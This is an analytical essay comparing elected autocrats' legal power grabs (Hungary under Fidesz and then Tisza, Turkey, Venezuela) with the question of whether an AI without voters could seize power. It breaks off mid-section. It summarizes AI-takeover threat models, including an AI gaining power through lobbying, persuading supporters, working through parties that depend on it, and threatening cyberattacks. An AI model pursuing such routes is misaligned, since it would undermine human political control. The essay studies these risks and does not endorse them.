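# How legal power grabs depend on electoral majorities and popular support, and whether an AI could do without them

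## Taking power by law, and why an AI without voters is a different case

A legal power grab concentrates power through laws, constitutional amendments, appointments and court rulings, without open force. The leaders best known for it in recent decades, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Viktor Orbán in Hungary, all won an election first, and they could change the law because people had voted for them. Some writers on AI risk think an AI system could come to power in a similar way. Whether an AI without voters could do so depends on what those leaders needed their voters for, and on whether the AI could get the same thing from somewhere else.

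### Backsliding, coups and self-coups

Political scientists use the term democratic backsliding for what Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, a study of sixteen countries, define as "the incremental erosion of democratic institutions, rules and norms" through the actions of elected governments. They look for damage to elections, to basic political rights, and to the checks that courts, legislatures and other bodies place on the executive. They call it erosion when a country suffers substantial damage in all three areas but remains a democracy, and reversion to authoritarian rule when the leader goes on to destroy free and fair elections.

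Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses "democratic backsliding" more broadly, to mean any state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including by coup. She calls the slow, legal variety executive aggrandizement. Elected executives weaken the checks on their power one at a time, making each change through some kind of vote or by decree of a freely elected official. The leader can therefore present every step as the will of the voters. The narrower meaning better suits a question about elected leaders, since a general does not need voters to carry out a coup.

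Bermeo defines a coup as an illegal attempt by military or other state elites to oust the sitting executive. In a self-coup, an elected president or prime minister breaks the law by suspending the constitution and taking power all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Bermeo, who looked only at democracies, found five in the 1990s and one, in Niger, from 2000 to 2013. Coups and self-coups are fast and plainly illegal, whereas backsliding is slow and each step is lawful or at least arguably so, which makes it hard for opponents to say when they should resist.

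A leader can also win votes after taking power. Bermeo examined twelve successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised to hold elections. The coup leaders or their favored candidates won half of the later elections that Western observers rated acceptable. In Fiji, the navy officer Frank Bainimarama led a coup in 2006, ruled by decree for more than seven years, and then won 59 percent of the vote in 2014. So an actor can take power without popular support and gain it later, provided that it has some other means, such as Bainimarama's soldiers.

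### Autocratic legalism

The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele uses the term autocratic legalism for a leader's use of an electoral mandate, together with constitutional and legal change, to pursue an illiberal agenda. For Scheppele, the first sign is a sustained attack on the institutions that are meant to check the leader, which the leader justifies by pointing to the election victory. The steps are often hard to interpret. Erdoğan added judges he had chosen to Turkey's Constitutional Court but also greatly increased its caseload, so critics could not easily tell whether he was packing the court or giving it the staff it needed. Orbán did much the same in Hungary a year later. Scheppele describes leaders who borrow such methods from one another and keep enough of the outward form of law and elections that an observer looking only for illegal acts will find little.

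In this account, winning an election gives the leader both the legal means to change the rules and a public justification for changing them. Scheppele also warned that voters who support such leaders at first will find them impossible to remove once the constitutional safeguards are gone. That is probably too strong as a general rule. In the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Prof. Corrales*, the political scientist Javier Corrales draws on work with Susan Stokes to argue that even heavily manipulated elections can stay competitive, and that an organized opposition can still use them to remove a leader who has eroded democracy. If Corrales is right, these leaders still need voters for years after they begin to dismantle the checks on their power.

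### An election, a constitutional majority and popular support

Winning an election, holding a constitutional majority and having popular support are different things, and leaders have had them in different combinations. People tend to conflate them when they talk about a leader's "mandate."

Winning an election gives a leader the powers of an office. Haggard and Kaufman accept that executives can do much damage on their own, but find that they cannot make the crucial changes to laws and institutions without a compliant legislature. They judge that controlling the legislature may not be sufficient to concentrate executive power, but it "certainly appears necessary". A friendly legislature can rewrite the laws on the judiciary, approve the leader's appointments and alter the electoral rules.

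A constitutional majority is enough seats, often two thirds, to amend the constitution without any opposition votes, which is more than a party needs to control the legislature. Popular support consists of people and what they are willing to do, and no rule converts it directly into seats. Even after voters had elected Correa president of Ecuador and then approved his new constitution with 64 percent of the vote, he cautioned, as Bermeo reports, that he and his supporters "had won the elections, but not power".

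A president might win a runoff with 51 percent of the vote, mostly because people feared the other candidate, while the president's party holds only 20 of the 150 seats in parliament. To amend the constitution through parliament, which takes 100 votes, the president would need 80 votes from other parties. Their members would have little reason to fear the president's voters if, a year after the election, only one citizen in five approved of the president's work.

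An AI might also come to have popular support without access to a legislative majority, or the reverse. A chatbot with millions of admirers would have a kind of popular support but no seats. A system that drafted every bill for a governing party with a two-thirds majority would have close access to a constitutional majority, though perhaps nobody outside the party would have heard of it.

### The analogy with Hitler and Putin

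*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) makes the plainest comparison between elected autocrats and AI. This short essay from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that neither Hitler nor Putin became a dictator overnight. Both first gained power through democratic processes, then consolidated it by removing checks and balances and crushing independent institutions. The essay adds that "[n]othing is stopping AI from taking a similar path."

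Eisenpress argues that competition would bring this about. Companies that refuse to use AI managers lose out to those that do. Political parties already use AI to target voters, and Eisenpress expects them to use it later to write their platforms and influence the choice of candidates, because the parties that use it well will win. Anyone who gives an AI an open-ended goal, such as increasing sales, also gives it a reason to gather power, since power makes most goals easier to reach. None of these steps requires the AI to have feelings or consciousness. Eisenpress adds that an AI could recruit human allies and use the threat of cyberattacks or bioterrorism to bargain, though such threats would be clearly illegal.

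The analogy with elected autocrats is useful for showing that a takeover can be gradual and that each stage can look normal. It is weaker on how the process begins. Hitler and Putin sought office in their own names, whereas in Eisenpress's account people keep voting for human parties, and the AI gains influence because those parties depend on it. The history of elected autocrats provides rather little evidence about whether this route to power works.

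A more direct objection is that Hitler and Putin both had millions of followers, and an AI starts with none. Even the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, needed the votes of elected members of parliament. These followers also did more than vote. A constituency here means everyone whose votes, work or loyalty a political actor can count on, including soldiers who obey orders and officials who process them. Unelected dictators have constituencies too because, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) puts it, even dictators rely on others to maintain their power.

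Every past ruler had a following, and whether an AI would need one depends on why they did. Political power may simply consist in other people's cooperation, in which case an AI without a constituency has no power to consolidate. Or rulers may have needed followers because one person can be in only one place and do only one person's work. An AI that can run as many copies at once does not have that limit. Because the historical record covers only human rulers, it cannot show on its own whether an AI would need followers.

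### People who use AI, and AI that acts for itself

"AI takes power" can describe two different events. In a human-led seizure, a president, general or company executive takes power using AI systems that do what that person wants. In an AI-led seizure, a misaligned AI takes power for itself.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This definition follows the usual technical sense of alignment. As a first approximation, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) write in *Misalignment or misuse?*, an aligned system tries to do what its designers or users want it to do. A misaligned AI need not be malicious or conscious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that only a conscious AI could be dangerous in this way as a common misconception, and notes that a system with poorly aligned values could pursue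 goals that no human desires. A human autocrat who wins an election has a program that appeals to some voters, but it is hard to see who would knowingly vote for goals that nobody shares.

The standard explanation for why such a system would want political power is the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means, including power and resources, are useful for a very wide range of ends, so a capable system would tend to seek them whatever its final goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this reasoning against the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who doubts that extreme power generally serves a goal better than moderate power. Trying to disempower humanity also has downsides, which might outweigh the gains. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that some goals have no limit in time or space, so more power keeps helping, and that a takeover would be easy for a sufficiently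 superior AI, so its downsides would be small.

The argument depends heavily on that last assumption. If an AI must first win over voters, legislators and officials, a takeover may be slow, expensive and easy to expose, and Sharadin's objection regains much of its force. The need for a constituency therefore affects both whether an AI would try to take power and whether it could succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung claim only that the argument is credible, and think establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

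Most published work on AI and the seizure of state power concerns human-led cases. Forethought's report is about small groups of people who use AI to stage a coup. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which covers the AI systems that companies run internally before release, mentions that either AI systems or the humans controlling them might seize government power. But the deliberate coup it describes is carried out by a small group of people, who with advanced AI would no longer need many conspirators. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined six AI systems in use under different political regimes, from the United States to China. It found features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies, and traced them to choices made by developers, administrators and users; none of the systems it describes has a political aim of its own.

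Less has been written about the AI-led case, and that writing is more speculative. *Unethical Research* (2016) imagined a malevolent AI that seeks control of legislatures through lobbying, because lobbying would take a fraction of the time and energy of other means. The AI might later enter politics itself so as not to depend on human assistants. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that deliberately avoids seeking physical power and builds a broad base of human support, on the reasoning that people who come to share its values will loosen the restrictions on it themselves. Neither scenario is based on experiments.

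Claims about AI-led seizures therefore often have to be inferred from work on human-led ones, and only part of that work carries over. If AI systems could do the work of a ministry for a president, they could presumably do it for themselves. But a president's office carries the legal authority to issue decrees, and others are used to obeying them. An AI acting without a president would have to get that authority and obedience some other way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general point that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest, and they treat autonomous misalignment and harmful human use as separate mechanisms that may need separate safeguards.

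Training an AI to be obedient may lower the risk that it seizes power itself but raise the risk that a person uses it to seize power, because, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe, a would-be dictator needs an AI aligned well enough to follow instructions. A human-led seizure can also turn into an AI-led one. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, then lose power to them.

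Writers who think an AI could overcome its lack of voters have proposed three ways. It could persuade enough people to back it or to want what it wants. It could work through human politicians who already have voters and offices. Or it could do without support if AI systems took over the work of the soldiers, officials and other workers whose cooperation every ruler has needed so far.

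## How votes become a constitutional majority, and what that majority permits

How much an AI would be hindered by having no voters depends partly on how many voters the elected autocrats had. Most of the well-known autocrats did not have majority support that gave them enough seats to rewrite the constitution. Hungary in 2010 comes close, but even there the electoral system supplied a good part of the constitutional majority.

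### How many votes the leaders had

Haggard and Kaufman examined the elections that brought each leader or party to power in the sixteen countries they studied, and concluded that the image of autocrats taking office with large majorities is "misleading". In five of the countries (Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Hungary, Russia and Venezuela), the winner had an absolute majority of the popular vote. Most of the others had less than half. Edgar Lungu won Zambia's presidency with 48.3 percent, against 46.7 percent for the runner-up. Donald Trump became president of the United States with 46.1 percent, two points less than Hillary Clinton. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega won with 38 percent, which was enough because a pact with a former president had lowered the share required to win from 40 percent to 35.

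The number of leaders who won a majority depends slightly on whether runoffs count. Jair Bolsonaro took 46.0 percent in the first round in Brazil and 55.1 percent in the runoff, and Haggard and Kaufman mention him as a possible sixth case. Rafael Correa took 23 percent in Ecuador's first round and 57 percent in the runoff, but they place him among the leaders with less than half. Including both men raises the number from five to seven of the sixteen, still a minority.

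Some presidents who won a majority of the vote still did not control the legislature. Hugo Chávez's party held only 14.8 percent of the seats when he took office in Venezuela, and the party behind Vladimir Putin held 16.2 percent. Evo Morales's party in Bolivia held 73 of the 130 seats in the lower house but only 12 of the 27 in the Senate.

Leaders mostly won constitutional majorities after some years in office. Morales's party held more than two thirds of both chambers after the 2009 election. Ortega's party went from 41.3 percent of the seats in 2006 to 68.4 percent in 2011. Putin's reached 76.2 percent in 2016, long after Haggard and Kaufman had stopped counting Russia as a democracy. By then these leaders could use public money, state media and government staff to win elections, and some of their rivals had split or joined them. Hungary is unusual because Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz,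 held two thirds of the seats as soon as it returned to government.

Haggard and Kaufman's choice of cases limits what we can conclude from these figures. They used data from V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on many aspects of democracy. Among countries that had met a fairly demanding standard of electoral democracy for at least eight consecutive years, they looked for a statistically significant fall from the country's best score on a broader index of liberal democracy. They found 29 cases between 1974 and 2017 and kept the 16 that at least two other measures also identified.

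Haggard and Kaufman selected only countries where democracy declined, so their sample cannot show how many leaders won 38 percent of the vote, or 53 percent, and then left the courts alone. They acknowledge this, and use the cases to see whether their proposed mechanisms are plausible. The sample also cannot show that an aspiring autocrat has to win an election, because they define backsliding as something that elected governments do. It can show that leaders who did come to power through elections did not need a majority of the vote.

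### How seats come to exceed votes

An electoral system can give a party with less than half of the votes more than half of the seats, which political scientists call a manufactured majority. In the same way, it can turn a modest majority of votes into a constitutional majority.

Single-member districts are the most familiar cause, but a divided opposition can matter as much. The candidate with the most votes takes a district's only seat, so a party with 40 percent support in each of a hundred districts wins all hundred seats if it faces two rivals with 30 percent each. If the rivals agreed on one candidate per district and kept all their voters, they would win every seat with 60 percent of the vote.

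A party can also beat divided opponents under proportional representation, where parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes. In Poland in 2015, the governing Civic Platform and its allies won 40.4 percent of the vote, and their main opponent, the Law and Justice party, won 37.6 percent. But a new liberal party split the centrist vote, and many votes went to parties that won no seats. Haggard and Kaufman report that Law and Justice won 51.1 percent of the seats, the first single-party majority in Poland since the end of communism.

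Those wasted votes were partly the result of a threshold, a minimum share of the vote that a party must reach to receive any seats. Votes for parties below the threshold don't count toward seats, and the remaining parties divide all the seats. Some countries also give bonus seats to the party that comes first. Greece gave the leading party fifty extra seats in its 300-seat parliament, so the left-wing party Syriza won 48.3 percent of the seats with 35.5 percent of the vote in September 2015.

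Turkey's 2002 election shows how a high threshold alone can turn a minority of votes into a large majority of seats. After a financial collapse, voters deserted the parties of the outgoing government, all of which fell below the 10 percent threshold. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP and the center-left CHP were the only parties to win seats. The AKP received 66.0 percent of the seats with 34.3 percent of the vote. That is about the share it would have had if officials had discarded nearly half of all ballots and divided the seats in proportion to the rest.

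Erdoğan did not design the threshold, which was older than the AKP. The party's share of the seats in 2002 also fell just short of two thirds, and it could not count on the same luck again. In 2011 it won 49.9 percent of the vote, nearly half as much again as in 2002, but its share of the seats was lower, at 59.3 percent, because far fewer of its opponents' votes were wasted. A party's share of the seats can depend more on how its opponents' votes are spread than on its own popularity.

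### The cube law

For elections between two parties in single-member districts, there is an old rule of thumb called the cube law. If V is a party's share of the two-party vote and S is its share of the seats, then

S/(1−S) = (V/(1−V))^3

The ratio of the two parties' seats is the cube of the ratio of their votes. A party with 51 percent of the vote gets about 53 percent of the seats, and one with 55 percent gets about 65 percent. When the vote is close to even, each extra percentage point of the vote brings roughly three extra percentage points of the seats.

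To find the vote that yields two thirds of the seats, we set S = 2/3. The left side is then 2, so V/(1−V) must be the cube root of 2, which is about 1.26. Solving for V gives 1.26/2.26, or about 55.75 percent. Under exact proportional representation the party would need 66.7 percent. In a country where six million people vote, the difference is about 650,000 voters. Raising the requirement for constitutional change from two thirds of the seats to four fifths would increase the vote needed under the cube law by only about six percentage points, to about 61.4 percent.

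The exponent of three isn't fundamental; it just happened to describe some countries tolerably well. If every district were a perfect copy of the country, a party with 51 percent of the vote would win every seat, while if people lived only among supporters of their own party, seats would match votes exactly. Real countries fall somewhere between these extremes.

The cube law fails badly once there are more than two serious parties. The table below compares the winner's actual share of seats with the share the cube law predicts from the winner's share of all votes (for Hungary, the votes cast in the districts). The vote shares come from Haggard and Kaufman.

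| Election | Winner | Votes (%) | Seats (%) | Seats under the cube law (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey 2002 | AKP | 34.3 | 66.0 | 12.5 |
| Poland 2015 | Law and Justice | 37.6 | 51.1 | 18.0 |
| Zambia 2016 | Patriotic Front | 42.0 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| Hungary 2010 | Fidesz | 53.5 | 68.1 | 60.4 |
| Hungary 2014 | Fidesz | 44.5 | 66.8 | 34.0 |
| Hungary 2018 | Fidesz | 47.5 | 66.8 | 42.5 |

Turkey and Poland elect their parliaments from party lists, so the cube law shouldn't be expected to work there. In Zambia and Hungary, it fails mainly because the opposition vote was split. Counting only the two largest parties is one possible correction, but it can produce an error in the opposite direction. In Hungary in 2010, the cube law would have given Fidesz about 95 percent of the seats that it and the Socialists won between them. Fidesz got 82 percent, partly because Hungary fills some of its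 seats from party lists, which reduces the effect of the districts.

The formula also treats both parties alike, so the party with more votes always wins. In real systems, the party with fewer votes sometimes wins. In 2016, Trump won the American electoral college by 304 votes to 227 despite receiving fewer popular votes. Where districts differ in size, or one party's supporters are concentrated in a few of them, the same number of votes can win more seats for one party than for the other.

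So 55.75 percent is only a rough guide. A party sometimes needs much less, as when Fidesz twice won two thirds of the seats with under half of the vote. But every party in these examples had many supporters. Even the AKP, which has the lowest figure in the table, had the support of about a third of Turkey's voters.

### Hungary in 2010

Hungary's Fidesz party made the most thorough use of a constitutional majority. *The Trajectory of Democracy* (Scheppele 2013), testimony to a US commission that monitors human rights in Europe, is the best short account of how it did so. Fidesz ran on a joint list with the Christian Democrats, a small party that always voted with it. In April 2010 the list won 52.7 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats, or 68.1 percent. The Socialists, who had been in government, won 19.3 percent of the vote and 59 seats. The far-right party Jobbik won 16.6 percent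 and 47 seats, and a new green party won 7.7 percent and 16 seats.

Fidesz turned 53 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats mainly through the single-member districts, where its opposition was split between the left and the far right. Haggard and Kaufman attribute the increase to the 5 percent threshold for entering parliament, but that can explain only a small part of it. Parties below the threshold won less than 4 percent of the vote combined, and excluding them raises Fidesz's share to only about 55 percent. The drafters of the 1990 election law wanted it to favor the winner so that the largest party could form a stable government.

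Scheppele argues that the old constitution was weak because it combined this election law with a rule that made the constitution easy to amend. Many democracies have electoral systems that favor the largest party, and many allow two thirds of parliament to amend the constitution. In Hungary, the two together allowed a party with a little over half of the vote to amend the constitution on its own. Fidesz needed 258 of the 386 seats for a two-thirds majority and won only five more than that.

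People had not voted for a new constitution either. Scheppele notes that Fidesz never said during the campaign that it would change the whole constitutional system, and that its popularity fell steadily after the election, and faster once it had begun to replace the constitution. But it kept the same number of seats until the next election. Orbán could get 258 members of parliament to vote the same way, which gave him the power to amend the constitution for four years. An outsider who controlled those members, human or AI, would in principle have had the same power without ever standing for election.

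### How Fidesz used its two thirds

Parliament could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote, under a rule that dated from the communist constitution of 1949. No second chamber could delay an amendment, and no referendum was required. Parliament also chose the prime minister, so the government and the parliamentary majority were in practice the same people. Fidesz amended the constitution twelve times in its first year.

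One obstacle remained to replacing the constitution altogether. In 1995, an earlier government, also with two thirds of the seats, had added a safeguard requiring a four-fifths vote before parliament could start drafting a new constitution. Four fifths of the 386 seats is 309, so Fidesz would have needed 46 votes from other parties and would have had to bargain with either the Socialists or Jobbik. But parliament could repeal the safeguard with an ordinary two-thirds amendment, and Fidesz did so a month into its term.

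Fidesz then wrote the new constitution in secret, allowed parliament one month to debate it, and passed it with only its own bloc's votes. A president chosen by Fidesz signed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2012. Fidesz had individual members introduce the bills for the constitution and many other important laws, because only government bills required public consultation. A new rule also let two thirds of parliament cut off debate on any subject. Some constitutional amendments went from proposal to final vote within a few weeks.

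The Constitutional Court was the main check on a government in this system. Since 1990 anyone in Hungary had been able to ask it to review a law, even if the law hadn't harmed them, and people had challenged nearly every law parliament passed. Judges had needed the approval of a majority of the parties in parliament and then a two-thirds vote, which had kept the Court politically mixed. Fidesz removed the requirement for party approval, so that its own two-thirds majority was enough to elect a judge, and raised the number of judges from eleven to fifteen. Within three years it had chosen nine of the fifteen, and Scheppele found that the new judges almost always sided with the government.

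Fidesz also reduced what the Court could do. Individuals could now bring a case only if a law had directly harmed them, which made it hard to challenge changes such as a new system for appointing judges. A quarter of the members of parliament could still ask for a review, but the opposition's third of the seats was split between the center-left and the far right, which were unlikely to act together. The Court could also no longer review tax and budget laws while the national debt was above half of the country's annual output.

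Despite all this, the Court struck down several of the government's laws in 2012. Fidesz responded in March 2013 with the Fourth Amendment to its new constitution. The amendment added some of the rejected laws to the constitution, cancelled all the Court's rulings from before 2012, and barred the Court from judging the content of any constitutional amendment. From then on, a government could make almost any policy lawful by putting it in the constitution, but only if it held two thirds of the seats.

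Fidesz also passed dozens of cardinal laws, which parliament can change only with a two-thirds vote. Hungary had such laws before 2010, and they were supposed to make the government seek the opposition's agreement on important subjects. But a government with two thirds of the seats can pass them alone, and a later government with an ordinary majority cannot change them. A defeated Fidesz would have needed only a little over a third of the seats to keep its laws in force. Fidesz used long appointments in the same way. Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele (2012), in *Hungary's Illiberal Turn*, point out that the new order gave the government great freedom to act while its appointees could veto what later governments tried to do.

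Finally, Fidesz rewrote the electoral law. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele 2026) describes rural districts with as few as 30,000 voters and city districts with up to 90,000, so a vote in the smallest districts counted about three times as much as one in the largest. This helped Fidesz, which was strong in the countryside. The law also included what Hungarians call winner compensation, which adds a winning candidate's surplus votes to their party's list total. A party that was already ahead in the districts therefore received more list seats too.

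Parliament now had 199 members, and a constitutional majority was 133. Fidesz won exactly 133 seats (66.8 percent) in 2014 with 44.5 percent of the votes in the districts, and the same number in 2018 with 47.5 percent. The old rules had turned a majority of the votes into two thirds of the seats, and the new ones did so with less than a majority. According to *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026), from the Slovak news service Teraz.sk, Fidesz governed with two thirds of the seats for 14 years in total.

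A government can weaken democracy without a constitutional majority. Legislative oversight of the executive declined in all of Haggard and Kaufman's sixteen countries except Greece, and this requires only that a legislature stop questioning the executive. A simple majority is often enough to approve the leader's appointments too. Governments in twelve of the sixteen also amended or replaced the constitution, but Poland and Serbia reached similar ends through other legislation, and Poland's government changed the courts with barely more than half of the seats. In Hungary, a two-thirds majority also let the government lawfully overrule the courts and bind later governments.

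### Tisza wins under Fidesz's rules

Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz for two decades and was almost unknown to the public three years earlier. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute that reported on the election with five other civil society groups, gives Tisza 53.2 percent of the list vote and Fidesz 38.6 percent. Turnout was almost 80 percent, a record. In the final count, Tisza won 141 of 199 seats, or 71 percent (Reuters, *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*, 2026). Fidesz won 52 seats and the far-right party Mi Hazánk won six.

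Tisza won a share of the vote half a percentage point higher than Fidesz did in 2010, and a share of the seats almost three points higher. It did so under an electoral law that Fidesz had written and kept adjusting. Fidesz had redrawn the districts in 2024 without consulting anyone outside the party, and had abolished the limit on campaign spending in 2025. International observers concluded in ODIHR's *Hungary's parliamentary elections* (2026) that the contestants did not have equal opportunities.

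The rules favored whichever party won the countryside, and Fidesz had assumed it always would. Scheppele describes a tipping point beyond which a party that wins enough rural districts gets far more seats than it would under a proportional system. Magyar, who knew from inside Fidesz how the system worked, spent two years campaigning in villages that earlier opposition leaders had seldom visited. He went to about 700 places, and Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts, as Scheppele recounts in Democracy Paradox's *Kim Lane Scheppele on Hungary's Narrow Path Back to Democracy*, a podcast interview from July 2026. Fidesz had won more than 80 of those districts in 2022.

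The opposition was also no longer divided. Most of the other opposition parties gave up their state funding and withdrew to avoid taking votes from Tisza, and only five parties presented national lists, the fewest since 1990. With almost a two-party contest, the cube law fits the result well. It would have given Tisza 72 percent of the seats won by the two main parties, and Tisza got 73 percent. Some of that agreement must be luck, because the formula is meant for districts and 45 of Tisza's 141 seats came from lists.

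Fidesz had spent sixteen years reducing the number of votes it needed, but it still needed many. When poor living standards and corruption turned enough of its voters away, the rules that had magnified its victories also magnified its defeat. Those rules could make a rural vote count for more, but Fidesz still needed rural people to vote for it.

### Undoing the system by the same means

Tisza could now amend the constitution as Fidesz had done, and it quickly began to. Its first amendment, the sixteenth to the constitution of 2012, limits prime ministers to eight years in office over a lifetime. The limit rules out Orbán, who has already served twenty years, and Magyar has agreed that it applies to him too.

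In July 2026, parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment, which goes much further. As Scheppele explains to Democracy Paradox, it lowers the retirement age for certain offices with immediate effect, which removes the country's president, Tamás Sulyok, and four Constitutional Court judges, including the Court's president. It also sets up an authority to recover stolen public money and lets future governments change policy on many subjects with an ordinary majority instead of a two-thirds one. Fidesz walked out of the vote, and only the six members from Mi Hazánk voted against.

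Tisza's reason for removing officials is that they are a bigger obstacle to it than existing laws. Verfassungsblog's *Péter Magyar's Cincinnatus Moment* (2026) observes that Tisza can change any law, including the constitution, but faces senior officials whom Fidesz appointed for very long terms. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) lists these officials, including the constitutional judges and the president. The judges serve for twelve years, and only five of the fifteen were due to leave before the next election. The president could refer new laws and amendments to their court.

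The Orbán government appointed all three members of the Fiscal Council, and any two of them can block the national budget. If parliament has not passed a budget by 31 March, the president can dissolve it and call an election. So a party with 71 percent of the seats could have lost office within a year through the actions of three unelected people. Such officials hold this power only because a party with two thirds of the seats gave it to them, and another party with two thirds can take it away.

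Critics object that Tisza is breaking the rule of law in order to repair it. When parliament shortens a term of office, the change normally applies to the next holder. Human Rights Watch protested that Hungary could not dismiss a president without due process. Scheppele expects the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, to take a similar view. Some liberal groups in Budapest, which have no members in the new parliament, have also criticized several of the new laws, and Scheppele agrees with some of their criticism.

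Tisza has also amended the constitution to limit members of parliament to twelve years in office. According to *A Tisza hozzányúl a választási rendszerhez, korlátozná a hatalmat* (Tüske, 2026), the limit would keep almost two thirds of current Fidesz members and half of Mi Hazánk's politicians from running at the next election. Márton Melléthei-Barna, Tisza's head of legal affairs, defends it as a proportionate way to bring new people into politics, and says Tisza adopted it early so that rivals would have until 2030 to prepare. A rule that removes most of an opposition party's experienced politicians would look alarming if Fidesz had passed it, and it is hard to see why it should look much better coming from Tisza.

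Scheppele concedes that removing the president and the judges violates the rule of law, but defends it on political grounds. She points out that the region's new democracies dismissed communist officials in large numbers after 1989, without objection from the organizations that object now. She mainly argues that governments that leave an autocrat's appointees in place achieve too little before the next election, and the autocrats return. Her essay on Magyar's prospects cites research finding that, of the democracies that recovered from an autocratic episode in the last thirty years, 90 percent had another within five years. In the interview she goes further and says that no recovery has lasted longer than five years.

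The 90 percent figure is a good reason to think recoveries are fragile, but it is weaker support for moving fast. At least as Scheppele reports it, the figure includes no comparison between governments that removed the old appointees quickly and those that did not. Poland's government, her main example of a slow recovery, lacked the votes to change its constitution, so it never had the choice that Tisza has.

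The Fourth Amendment of 2013 has also become useful to Fidesz's opponents. Fidesz passed it to stop the Constitutional Court from judging the content of constitutional amendments, and democrats inside and outside Hungary condemned it. Melléthei-Barna now relies on it, arguing in Tüske's report that Sulyok would only gain time by taking his removal to the Court, since it may examine only whether parliament followed the correct procedure. Scheppele, writing before the vote, thought the judges might block the change anyway.

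Whether Tisza's two-thirds majority turns out differently from Fidesz's depends largely on whether Tisza gives up the power it confers. *Explaining Hungary's Paradox*, a commentary from the European Center for Populism Studies, describes a choice between rebuilding pluralist institutions and repeating Orbán's methods in pro-European language. Scheppele suggests that an early test will be whether Tisza picks a loyalist or someone above party politics as the next president.

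Melléthei-Barna has promised that Tisza will go further and write a new constitution. The party would probably confirm it by referendum and then, a year and a half to two years later, pass a more proportional electoral law that would very likely prevent any single party from winning two thirds of the seats. After that, any change to the constitution or a cardinal law would need the agreement of several parties. The order matters because Tisza would write the constitution while it still had two thirds of the seats, and only then make such majorities unlikely. The fairer electoral law would make it very hard for later governments to change the constitution, whether Tisza had drafted it with its opponents and most parties had accepted it, or had written it alone.

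## Legal power grabs without an elected supermajority

Fidesz could rewrite Hungary's constitution because it held two thirds of the seats in parliament. Most leaders who dismantled democracies had fewer, at least at first, and had to make up for the missing votes in other ways. Some held referendums, and others relied on friendly judges, ordinary laws or deals with rival politicians. Hitler's government arrested many of its opponents. Some of these methods required very little popular support.

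### Four pathways

*Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, by Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, compares fifteen countries and describes four ways democracy eroded in them. It classes six, including Hungary, Turkey, India and Poland, as cases of legislative capture, in which a disciplined party or coalition passes whatever the executive wants. Voters elect that party or coalition and keep re-electing it.

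In a plebiscitary override, a popular president who controls few seats uses a referendum or a constituent assembly to bypass the legislature. Venezuela and Ecuador are the two examples. This pathway depends the most on the public, because the president's supporters have to turn out and win several votes within a year or two.

A president who lacks a supermajority in parliament and the votes to win a referendum may attempt an executive power grab by ruling through decrees, filling independent agencies with loyalists or closing parliament. Kais Saied closed Tunisia's parliament in 2021. He could do this without a public vote as long as people did not resist in large numbers, and the army backed him from the start. Similar attempts in Brazil and Malawi failed, partly because the courts and much of the military did not cooperate.

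In elite collusion, the fourth pathway, politicians from rival parties share out public offices and protect one another. Riedl and colleagues find it in Nicaragua, Guatemala, Benin and Indonesia. It works best when citizens are passive or poorly organized. But a politician's place in the deal depends partly on how many votes they can deliver, so participants still have to look after their constituencies.

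Countries often move from one pathway to another. Hugo Chávez used referendums to win control of Venezuela's legislature and then governed through it, while Saied closed parliament and later held a referendum. Riedl and colleagues picked their cases to cover a range of outcomes, so the number of countries on each pathway is only weak evidence of how common that pathway is.

### Venezuela in 1999

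Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with well over half the vote, but he had no majority in Congress. According to IRI's *Venezuela's 1998 Presidential, Legislative and Gubernatorial Elections* (2021), his alliance of fourteen mostly leftist parties had won about a third of the vote for Congress a month earlier. The two parties that had dominated Venezuela for forty years still held 27 of the 54 seats in the Senate.

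Venezuela's 1961 constitution gave both chambers of Congress a vote on any amendment and contained no procedure for electing a constituent assembly. The constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer-Carías explains the legal dispute that followed in *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution Making Process*. He sat in the assembly as an opponent of Chávez and campaigned against the constitution it produced, so his account is partisan, but it is detailed on the law.

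In January 1999, two weeks before Chávez took office, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could consult the people about an assembly. The judges had also been asked whether Congress had to amend the constitution first, but they avoided the question. On his first day as president, Chávez decreed a referendum that would have let him alone decide how Venezuelans elected the assembly and how long it sat. The Court then made him put the electoral rules to the voters too. The Organization of American States' *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* (2000) notes that the Court also struck out a phrase calling the assembly an "originating authority", which would have placed it above the existing constitution.

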